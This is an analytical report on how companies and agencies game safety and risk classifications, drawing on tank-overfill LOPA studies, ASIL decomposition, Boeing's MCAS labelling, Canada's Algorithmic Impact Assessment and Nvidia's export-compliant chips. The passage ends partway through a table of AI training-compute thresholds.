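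Several companies also took credit for things that did not belong in the calculation. Company G multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these reduced the calculated risk tenfold, which is equivalent to one SIL. Chambers and colleagues said it should remove both. Other companies used low staffing twice, to argue that nobody was likely to be near the tank and that a fire was unlikely to kill anyone.

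Company F's result depended on its choice of limit. It considered an accident that would kill one person but used its limit for accidents that kill between one and ten, 3 in 100,000 years. It therefore needed to reduce the risk by a factor of less than 5, too little for even SIL 1, and it proposed no new equipment. Chambers and colleagues suggested that 1 in a million years might be more suitable. With that limit and the company's other figures unchanged, the required factor would have been about 140, or SIL 2. The company later decided to install a SIL 2 system.

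Only one of the 15 studies included a sensitivity test, which repeats the calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes. That test varied only one input. Such tests are particularly important near a boundary between SILs, where a small change can reverse the decision. The reviewers in effect did one for Company B by replacing several of its values with ones they thought more realistic. The required PFD fell from 0.00264 to 0.000125, which raised the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. But they warned that some of the company's other inputs might be too pessimistic, and settled on "at least" SIL 2.

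These faults mostly made the sites look safer, but that does not prove anyone intended it. An analyst who copies a number from a standard may be short of time or knowledge. The reviewers also found errors that made sites look less safe, such as Company G's assumption that its level-gauging system would fail every two years, which they considered overly cautious.

### After the guidance

In December 2009, an industry group published detailed guidance on LOPA that drew on the review. Regulators asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks like those at Buncefield. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) found that the new studies included somewhat more supporting evidence but still contained many of the same mistakes.

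In one study, an operator read a tank's level from the gauge, and a colleague checked it by dipping the tank. The company assumed that each would make a mistake once in 1,000 times, and multiplied the two rates to get one in a million. HSE's specialists regard even one in 1,000 as a very low error rate for an operator. People who work together also tend to share assumptions and rely on each other, so a second check may reduce the error rate only slightly. If the second operator caught half of the first one's mistakes, the combined rate would be one in 2,000, which is 500 times the company's figure.

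Other companies counted an alarm as a safeguard against the failure of the gauge that triggers it. One engineer could not say where his company's error rates had come from, only that it had always used them. No company listed a specialist in human error among the people who worked on its study, although human error dominated many of the results.

These errors persisted after the guidance, which is weak evidence of gaming. A company that benefits from a mistake has little reason to look for it, but LOPA is also harder than it looks, and the sites had only about a year to learn from the guidance.

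IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, limits what a company can claim for an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard's requirements. The company cannot claim that the system fails less often than about once in 11 years, or that it reduces risk by a factor of more than 10 when it acts as a safeguard. Several of the original 15 studies exceeded these limits, and Chambers and Pearson found later studies that took credit for a single component as if it were the whole system. The limits still gave reviewers grounds to reject a claim without having to prove the company's estimate wrong.

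### One safety function counted as two

Bridges and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that one of them has seen companies split a single safety function into two on paper to get a lower PFD. In their example, a tank has two sensors, either of which can detect a high level, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Both sensors signal one controller, which operates both valves. A company might describe this as two separate functions, each with its own sensor and valve, and multiply their PFDs.

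To see how much difference this makes, suppose each sensor fails on 2% of demands, each valve on 3% and the controller on 0.5%. Suppose also that 10% of sensor failures and 10% of valve failures have a common cause that disables both sensors or both valves, such as a technician calibrating both sensors wrongly.

If the analyst treats the equipment as two functions, each has a PFD of 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.055. Multiplying 0.055 by itself gives 0.003, a risk reduction factor of about 330, which is SIL 2.

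But the controller is the same box in both functions, and if it fails, neither valve closes. The correct calculation adds up the ways in which the whole system can fail:

| Cause of failure | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| One cause disables both sensors | 10% of 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| One cause disables both valves | 10% of 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Both sensors fail separately | 0.018 × 0.018 | 0.0003 |
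| Both valves fail separately | 0.027 × 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| Total | | 0.0111 |

The risk reduction is about 90, which is SIL 1. Shared causes, which the first calculation leaves out, account for nine-tenths of the total.

The figures are invented and the method is simplified. Adding the probabilities slightly overstates the total, because two of the failures can happen together. The calculation also uses average PFDs, although equipment becomes more likely to have failed the longer it goes without a test. Allowing for that would lower the false figure to about 250 and the correct one to about 88, so the levels would stay the same. In practice, analysts often have to guess the common-cause share, and a different share could change the result.

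The company could reach SIL 2 honestly by buying a second controller. If 10% of controller failures also had a common cause, and either controller could use both sensors and both valves, the risk reduction would rise to about 150. With the split, the company can claim more than twice that benefit on paper at no cost.

A company can also get a flattering result by following the standards. Bridges and colleagues object that the usual SIL calculation covers only the instruments and leaves out human errors, such as staff switching a safety function off for maintenance and forgetting to switch it back on. They say including these errors can reduce a function from SIL 3 to SIL 1. Data on relief valves, which release excess pressure from vessels, show how large the omission can be. Several companies found that the relief valves themselves failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. But 1% to 4% of the time,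 the relief valve could not work because someone had left a nearby pipe valve closed, even with a tag on the pipe valve saying it must stay open.

### Splitting that the rules allow

Car designers may split a safety requirement openly. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, grades requirements by *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. A further category, QM, needs only ordinary quality control. Designers set the level by considering how severe a hazard is, how often the car will be in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver could control it. Unlike the industrial standard, ISO 26262 does not set precise acceptable probabilities of failure, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. A reviewer therefore cannot check a split by recalculating the PFD, the way one could in the tank example.

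The standard gives each grade a number. QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, according to *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements* by Azevedo, Parker and colleagues. If a hazard can occur only when two independent components both fail, their grades need only add up to the grade of the hazard. Two B components can therefore meet a D requirement, and so can a C and an A.

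This *decomposition* can save a lot of money. Azevedo and colleagues use illustrative costs of 10 for an A component, 20 for B, 40 for C and 50 for D. Two braking devices in a car would cost 100 if both had to meet grade D, but only 40 if each could meet grade B. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) recommends decomposition when a component is too complex or too expensive to develop to a high grade, or when its supplier did not develop it to the standard at all.

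*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets out two conditions that are meant to stop this split from lowering safety. The components must be "sufficiently independent", and each must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. If they are not independent enough, both keep the original grade, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Splitting a requirement between two sensors that share a controller would then gain nothing, because a fault in the controller could disable both, and the controller would still have to meet grade D.

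Designers sometimes start from the grade they want. Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, prefer the name "requirements decomposition", because the designer is supposed to divide a requirement into two redundant ones, not a machine into cheaper pieces. The Japanese engineering blogger sakurai (2020), in *「ASIL」分解の誤解* ("Misunderstandings of ASIL decomposition"), quotes their complaint that people often treat decomposition as "an objective", asking how to build a grade D system out of grade B elements before considering whether the design has any independent parts. The blogger says the same question is typical in Japan.

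Ward and Crozier give the example of a car that steers with all four wheels. Losing control of its direction is a grade D hazard. A designer wrongly splits the requirement into grade C for steering the front wheels and grade A for steering the rear ones. The sum is correct, since C (3) plus A (1) equals D (4), but if the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels cannot keep the car on the road. Neither half meets the original requirement. Sakurai (2020) adds that both halves take their commands from the same electronic controller, so they are not independent either.

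Software can now search for the cheapest way to divide grades among components. Azevedo and colleagues tested their program on a simplified braking system for a single wheel and found 125 possible allocations, which it could rank by cost. This search isn't gaming if the components really are independent, but the program relies on the designer's model for which failures can occur separately. Azevedo and colleagues list the difficulty of proving independence as one of the things designers must still consider themselves. In aviation, including on the Boeing 737 MAX, the rigour a design needs likewise depends on the class its maker assigns to each hazard.

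### Companies that overstate their risk

Bridges and colleagues report that, in their consultancy's experience, industry has tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it did not need. If companies routinely gamed these calculations, most would instead have too little protection.

Some analysts assume that a vessel will burst as soon as its pressure passes the point at which the relief valve should open. Manufacturers test these vessels at 130% or 150% of that pressure, and Bridges and colleagues would not expect a catastrophic rupture below 300%. Some companies ask which SIL a new function needs before asking whether they need one. The resulting surplus equipment is expensive and can also do harm, because false alarms shut the plant down and accidents can happen during the restart.

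LOPA was developed partly to avoid unnecessary equipment. In the 1990s, some draft standards would have imposed a minimum SIL for each type of accident, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. Some of its originators wanted a way to show that those safeguards were enough. A lower SIL can therefore be correct, and a company that argues for one may have better information than the person who set the higher level.

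The British review also offers some evidence against widespread gaming. Consultants carried out most of the 15 studies, and 11 of the studies recommended installing a SIL-rated system. Company D's calculation, which put an overfill at once in 300 million years, required only SIL 1, but its consultant recommended SIL 2. The review's appendix lists 12 studies that fell short of their risk limit, and in nine of them the recommended or chosen SIL was higher than the listed shortfall required. That count is rough because the appendix and the main text give different shortfalls for three companies.

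Those studies may not be typical, however. The companies submitted them after a disastrous explosion, when investigators had already called for highly reliable equipment, and the regulator preferred SIL-rated automatic shut-off systems wherever possible. A consultant who recommended less would have had to defend that choice to an inspector. Companies do most LOPA studies on their own plants for internal purposes, where no inspector reads them. Bridges and colleagues think there have been several million LOPA studies in total.

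Accident records cannot show how often the calculated risks are too low. If companies calculated an accident rate of 2 in 100,000 years for each of 1,000 tanks, and were right, the tanks would have an average of 0.2 accidents in total per decade. If the true rate were ten times higher, they would average 2, but there would still be about a one in seven chance of none in a given decade. A depot might have to wait centuries to compare its predicted and actual accident rates, whereas lenders can compare predicted and actual defaults within a few years.

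Some of the inputs are easier to check. A company that tests its shut-off valves every year will soon learn whether they fail 3% or 30% of tests, and it can record each time an alarm sounded and nobody responded. Bridges and colleagues say that failing to keep and audit such records has been a huge problem. They estimate that a plant should get 20 to 100 near-miss reports for every accident that causes a loss, while the industry actually gets about 2.

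## Do teams relabel systems or permissions to fall under a lighter rule?

Before anyone can score a system, someone has to describe what it is, what it may do and who approves its actions. This description often determines which questions an assessor asks, and sometimes whether the system is assessed. The team that built the system usually writes the description, because nobody else knows the system as well. A team that would prefer a lighter category may be able to get it by changing how it words the description.

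Suppose a company lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) run without review if they only read data, briefly reviews agents whose actions a person approves, and requires a full safety assessment for agents that act alone. One team, whose agent pays suppliers' invoices, avoids the full assessment by having a clerk click "approve" on each payment. If the agent submits 2,400 payments in an eight-hour day, the clerk has 12 seconds for each and will probably miss most of the wrong ones. Another team calls its agent read-only because it just reads invoices and reports which are due, but a second program automatically pays every invoice listed in the report.

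Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. If the clerk had 40 payments a day to review instead of 2,400, the clerk's approval could be a real improvement, but the agent would be in the same tier. To tell the two situations apart, a reviewer would need to know how often the clerk refuses a payment and how many bad ones get through.

Outsiders rarely learn why a team chose one description over another. The Boeing 737 MAX is an exception, because Congress investigated after two crashes and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

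### A new function under an old name

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Boeing fitted larger engines to the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards.

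Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilot.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX with little retraining. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grades this training from A to E. Pilots can do Level B on a computer, whereas Level E requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted the MAX to require nothing above Level B. At an October 2019 hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its chair, Peter DeFazio, said Boeing had offered Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed retraining, or about $300 million on that one contract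 (hearing record, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

In May 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. An entry in the company's compliance database recorded a complaint that "every new buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training, which cost Boeing and the airlines money. It also recorded a suggestion to drop the name and treat the software as part of a "revised speed trim". Speed Trim was an existing function that also adjusted the tail automatically. According to an email summarising the meeting, if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact".

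The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan. The group also planned to give European regulators a presentation consistent with that description.

The House committee accepts that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But pulling back on the control column stopped Speed Trim and not MCAS, according to a Boeing presentation in the hearing record. MCAS also moved the tail faster. A pilot who mistook MCAS for Speed Trim could therefore have expected the natural reaction, pulling back, to stop it.

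Another reason Boeing did not treat MCAS as new was that it had already put a version on a military refuelling tanker. Boeing's internal procedures therefore did not require engineers to evaluate MCAS individually as a novel feature of the MAX. However, the tanker's version had less power, used at least two sensors and moved the tail only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. The MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

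### The hazard class

Aircraft makers also classify possible failures by severity, mainly as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic. A Catastrophic failure means multiple deaths and normally the loss of the plane. The class determines how rare the failure has to be. By long-standing convention for airliners, a Major failure may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a Hazardous one once in 10 million and a Catastrophic one once in a billion. Moving up one class therefore makes the requirement 100 times stricter, compared with 10 times for moving up one safety integrity level.

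Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as Major in normal flight and Hazardous in more extreme conditions. It then argued that a system reliable enough for the first rating would also satisfy the second, because a plane is outside normal conditions only one time in 1,000. With the conventional limits, one failure in 100,000 hours multiplied by 1 in 1,000 gives one in 100 million hours, which is a tenth of the Hazardous limit.

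The lower rating also meant less analysis. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had not evaluated unintended activation in its system safety analysis because it had rated the event as Major. It said this omission was consistent with FAA regulations and its own process. The Major rating also did not require a second sensor. A Catastrophic rating would have made reliance on one sensor very hard to defend, since under FAA guidance no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

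The rating depended on how fast pilots would react. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot dealt with an unintended activation in about four seconds, helped by good teamwork. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should raise the rating, assuming some pilots would be too slow, but they did not raise it. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but could find no record that it had shared any of them with the FAA.

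One of those documents, included in the hearing record, bases the rating on "pilot training to recognize the runaway", meaning an uncontrolled movement of the tail. Boeing held that pilots already knew the standard procedure for a runaway and did not need to know about MCAS. But a faulty sensor also sets off many other warnings, which pilots do not face in a standard runaway. Boeing had not tested how those warnings would affect pilots' reactions, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The assumption that pilots would respond quickly kept the hazard class down, and describing MCAS as an old function helped keep it out of their training.

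### More power in the same class

MCAS originally worked only at high speeds and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at those speeds.

Boeing did reconsider the hazard class after the fourfold increase in movement. Its engineers simulated the larger movement at low speed and rated an unintended activation there as only Minor. They concluded that the high-speed case, where the limit was still about 0.65 degrees, should determine the overall rating, so the class stayed the same.

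The simulations covered single unintended activations but not the other effects of the fault that might cause them. Boeing had finished a separate study of single and multiple failures before the redesign, and its procedures did not require it to repeat the study afterwards. Engineers had also left the case of one sensor giving a wrong reading out of that study, because they had chosen other cases they considered worse.

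On the morning the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances the following March, killing 157.

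### What Boeing and the regulator say

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the software, by name and as a "new" system. It pointed out that the 2013 group had kept the name in the end. It also said it had told the FAA many times about extending MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the redesigned software at work during certification flights.

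The House committee agrees that the FAA received this information, including some that described MCAS as new, and acknowledges that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting. It objects to how the information was emphasized. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS in early briefings as a change to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not look at it in detail. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had failed to update some certification documents after the redesign.

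The FAA drafted its own review after the Lion Air crash but never finalised it. In the draft, it found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no rule violations. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the plane's certification complied with the regulations. The committee takes this as a sign that the regulations were inadequate, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in under five months.

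The 2013 records leave little doubt about why the group chose its description, but how much difference the description made is less certain. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed that, with full knowledge of the software, the FAA would probably have written one and discovered that MCAS could overpower the pilot's controls. But the panel also blamed the way information reached separate groups in fragments. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the 91 certification plans over to Boeing, so even if the group had described MCAS more candidly, a Boeing employee might still have reviewed it.

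The description was also less misleading in 2013, when the software was weak and rarely active, than after 2016. A team can choose a label for a modest system and keep it as the system becomes more powerful. The change is easy to miss because nobody has to relabel anything.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian government departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate administrative decisions, such as who gets a permit or a benefit. The assessment is a questionnaire, and its total score determines which of four impact levels applies. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce the risk, worth up to 77.

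The first set gives the raw score. If a department earns less than 80% of the points in the second set, the raw score stands. If it earns 80% or more, it may deduct 15%:

current score = raw score, if mitigation points < 61.6

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation points ≥ 61.6

The department then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage:

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
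|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Higher levels bring stricter requirements for matters such as outside review and human involvement.

The 15% deduction adds a second threshold, since a system needs 62 mitigation points to earn it. A system with a raw score of 95 is at 56%, which is Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but with 62 its score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. One more safeguard on the list can therefore lower a system's level, whether or not that safeguard does much. For most other systems, the 62nd point would earn the deduction but leave the level unchanged.

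The instructions also give teams a reason not to investigate risks. A department that does not know the answer to a question is told to choose the option with the lowest score, so a team that has not looked into a risk may get a lower score than one that investigated and found a problem.

### "Decides" or "recommends"

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on how far the department is automating the decision. The options are full automation, where the system makes the decision, and partial automation, where it supports an officer with assessments, recommendations or "intermediate decisions".

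In an earlier version of the questionnaire, partial automation scored 2 points. Suppose full automation scores 4, which is the most that any answer received in one published assessment from that version. A system that would otherwise have 82 points then comes out as follows:

| Description | Mitigation points | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides | 50 | 86 | 50.9% | III |
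| The system recommends | 50 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| The system decides | 62 | 73.1 | 43.3% | II |

On its own, this answer matters only to systems within a couple of points of a boundary, but the same description can influence other answers. If an officer has the final say, a team may feel justified in reporting that the software exercises no judgement, which saved 4 points in the earlier version. The team may also give lower ratings for the effect on people's rights, equality, health and finances. If each of those four ratings fell by one point, the total saving would be 10 points, enough to reduce a score of 94 to 84.

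IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) shows how Canada's immigration department handled these questions for software it uses to process work permit applications from people already in the country. The software follows rules written by staff and involves no machine learning. It picks out routine applications and can declare those applicants eligible, but it can't declare anyone ineligible. An officer checks for other reasons to keep the person out, such as a security concern, and makes the final decision on the permit.

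The department chose "partial automation" on the questionnaire. That is reasonable if the decision is whether to grant the permit. If the decision is whether the applicant is eligible, the software makes it alone in routine cases. The questionnaire's wording supports the department's choice, because intermediate decisions count as partial automation.

IRCC answered that the stakes of these decisions were very high, which added 4 points. It then rated the software's likely effect on rights, equality, health and finances as "little to no impact", which added 1 point each, largely because the software could only approve applications and officers handled every refusal. It also answered that the algorithm would not be a trade secret, which added no points, although it said elsewhere that it might withhold the rules from the public to protect the immigration system. That answer may be correct,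 since a rule can be confidential without being a trade secret, but withholding the rules could still prevent applicants from learning why the software did not approve them.

None of this is likely to have changed the result. The system scored 52, which put it at Level II. On today's scale, 52 is 31% of the maximum. Adding 2 points for full automation and 3 for each of the four impact ratings would bring it to 66, or 39%, which is still Level II. The comparison is rough because the older version had different questions, but the system appears to have been well below the Level III boundary.

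The assessment relied on officers' involvement to justify the low impact ratings that kept its score down, but Level II does not require that involvement. Its rules allow decisions "without direct human involvement". The department still could not remove the officers without a new assessment, because doing so would change what the system does.

### When the label decides whether a rule applies

In Canada, saying that a system recommends decisions rather than making them lowers its risk score by only a few points. The rules still apply, because they cover partial automation even where an officer makes the final decision, according to Government of Canada guidance (2024).

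Other laws depend more on how a company describes its system. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of hiring software only if the software substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An employer that regards its tool as a minor factor can conclude that the law does not apply. The European Union's AI Act normally treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring. A provider may decide that its system is exempt because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The exemption is not available if the system builds profiles of individuals.

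These exemptions have a sensible purpose, since a program that only puts job applications into alphabetical order does not need a bias audit. But the scored party can gain far more from a change of wording here than under Canada's questionnaire. A company that takes an exemption avoids most of the obligations at once, and it may leave no score for anyone to check.

### Checking the Canadian levels

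Departments must publish their final assessments. Besides the work-permit software, they cover a machine-learning tool for employment insurance, which scored 30, which is Level I, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* from PSPC, the department that runs the government's payroll, puts an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Level II. Level II requires an outside review and a public notice, and the employment insurance team needed neither at Level I.

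Three assessments are too few to show whether departments slant their answers, and they give only weak evidence about whether departments seek the 15% deduction. Neither the work-permit software nor the employment insurance tool received it, but the departments had little reason to seek it. The employment insurance tool was already at the lowest level, and the deduction would have left the work-permit software with about 44 points, which is 26% on today's scale and still just inside Level II.

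The tool's designers saw early on that they needed to check its results. In 2018 Noel Corriveau, an adviser at the Treasury Board Secretariat, proposed presenting the questionnaire at a machine-learning conference. In *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, he asked researchers to run as many test cases as possible to see whether the questionnaire assigned the right level of risk. The officials in charge have since revised the questions and scoring several times and still call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

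Some of the revisions make it harder to defend a low answer. The work-permit assessment asked what effect a decision "will likely" have on people's rights, while the 2025 wording asks what effect it "could" have. The new version also asks departments to explain how they chose their rating for rights, including which human rights frameworks they considered. It adds a question about what would happen if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

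Departments can easily find out how many points each answer will bring. The questionnaire is online and gives the result as soon as a user completes it. In the questionnaire's public code, the Government of Canada explains that each answer's label contains its points, so "item1-3" is worth three. A team could try several descriptions of its system before submitting one, much as the European bank's loan officers tried several sets of figures.

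Departments also publish the reasons for their answers, which makes independent re-scoring easier. An outside assessor would still have to rely on the department's description unless officials let them see the system in use. Earlier drafts may be harder to obtain. Departments complete the assessment at the design stage and again before the system goes into service, but the Treasury Board asks them to publish the second version as the final result. The published assessment might not show that a system had moved from Level III to Level II.

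## Have legal limits on computing power changed how chips and AI models are built?

Legal limits have clearly changed chip design. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has twice redesigned products for China to fall below American export limits. The evidence about AI models is much weaker. Several laws now set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, but public estimates of that computation are too rough to show whether developers keep their models below the thresholds.

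Regulators use computing power as a stand-in for risk because they can measure it before there is a model to test. Models trained with more computation tend to perform better, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls computing power an indirect but objective measure of risk that lets regulators act early. Developers have to reserve their chips in advance, so they usually know whether a model will cross a threshold before they finish training it.

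### The A800 and H800

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, therefore set limits on both calculation and communication. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both of these:

- a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value
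- a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), as the law firm Covington explains in Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022)

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its transfer rate was exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which kept the processing speed but cut the transfer rate to 400 GB/s. Nvidia risked losing about $400 million of sales in one quarter, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. Nvidia later made the H800 from its faster H100 in the same way. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives the H800's transfer rate as 300 GB/s, though other specifications list 400 GB/s.

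Slowing the links was legal and did make the chips worse for large clusters. But a year later BIS concluded that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, which would mean Nvidia had lowered its chips' score much more than their risk.

### The October 2023 redefinition

BIS then dropped the limit on transfer rates, as Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reports. That was enough to catch the A800, whose processing score had been above 4,800 all along. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also introduced *performance density*, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips going to China, the new limits were:

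| Processing score | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |

BIS added the density limit to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that had the same combined power. Suppose a manufacturer divides a chip that scores 6,000 into three that score 2,000 each. If each measures 250 square millimetres, its density is 8 and it still needs a licence. To bring the density below 3.2, the manufacturer would have to spread the same processing over more than 625 square millimetres, which wastes expensive silicon. However, the density limit doesn't apply to chips that score under 1,600.

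The rule also leaves some room for relabelling, because a chip that scores below 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

The research firm Rhodium Group took the redefinition as a warning to chip designers. Its *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summed up the message about building powerful chips for China as "don't even bother", because the rules would catch up.

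### The H20

Within a month, details had emerged of three more Nvidia chips for China, of which the H20 was the most powerful. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* lists it at 296 trillion operations per second, including the speed gained by skipping zeros. The official score excludes that gain, halving the figure to 148. The H20 therefore scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. Its density is 2.9, under the limit of 3.2.

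| Chip | Processing score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 300 or 400 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis described the new products as "perfectly straddling the line" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*. A company that builds to a published limit can fairly say that the government chose that limit. According to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules*, Nvidia would not comment on SemiAnalysis' report but had already said it would keep complying with the rules.

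Nvidia cut the H20 much further than the A800, leaving it with only about 15% of the H100's processing speed. But it cut only what the new rule measured. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* reports that the transfer rate, which no longer counted, went back up to 900 GB/s. The H20 also had 96 gigabytes of fast memory, more than the standard H100. Memory matters a great deal when a model is answering questions rather than training. The think tank IFP notes that Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but outperforms it at this work because of its memory.

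The redesigned chips were good enough for advanced AI. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek relied largely on H800s and H20s to train V3 and R1, models that surprised many American policymakers. The H800 was on sale for less than seven months before the 2023 rule blocked it.

### The rules now in force

The government also blocked the H20 in April 2025, then said three months later that it would approve licences, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on some far more powerful chips. BIS now considers licences for China case by case if a chip's processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s (BIS, 2026). It still presumes it will refuse licences for more powerful chips.

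The January rule guards against redesign by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States on 13 January 2026, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). A new chip made to fit the limits would not qualify. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X at 20,800, only 1% below the limit. AMD was selling the chip before the limit existed, and BIS names it in the rule as an example of what qualifies, so the small gap seems to come from BIS fitting the threshold to the chip, not from bunching.

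Chinese companies can also rent chips in another country. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing score. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked. At 15,832 points each, about 760 H200s would reach it. Two sites with 500 H200s each would exceed the limit only if they were linked. An operator could cut the link to stay below it, but customers could then no longer use all 1,000 chips as one system.

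The American limits may not be what is holding back chip sales to China for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Training thresholds in law

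Laws on AI models count the total number of arithmetic operations in training, not the speed of the chips. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the values that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10% below the European threshold.

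| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours |

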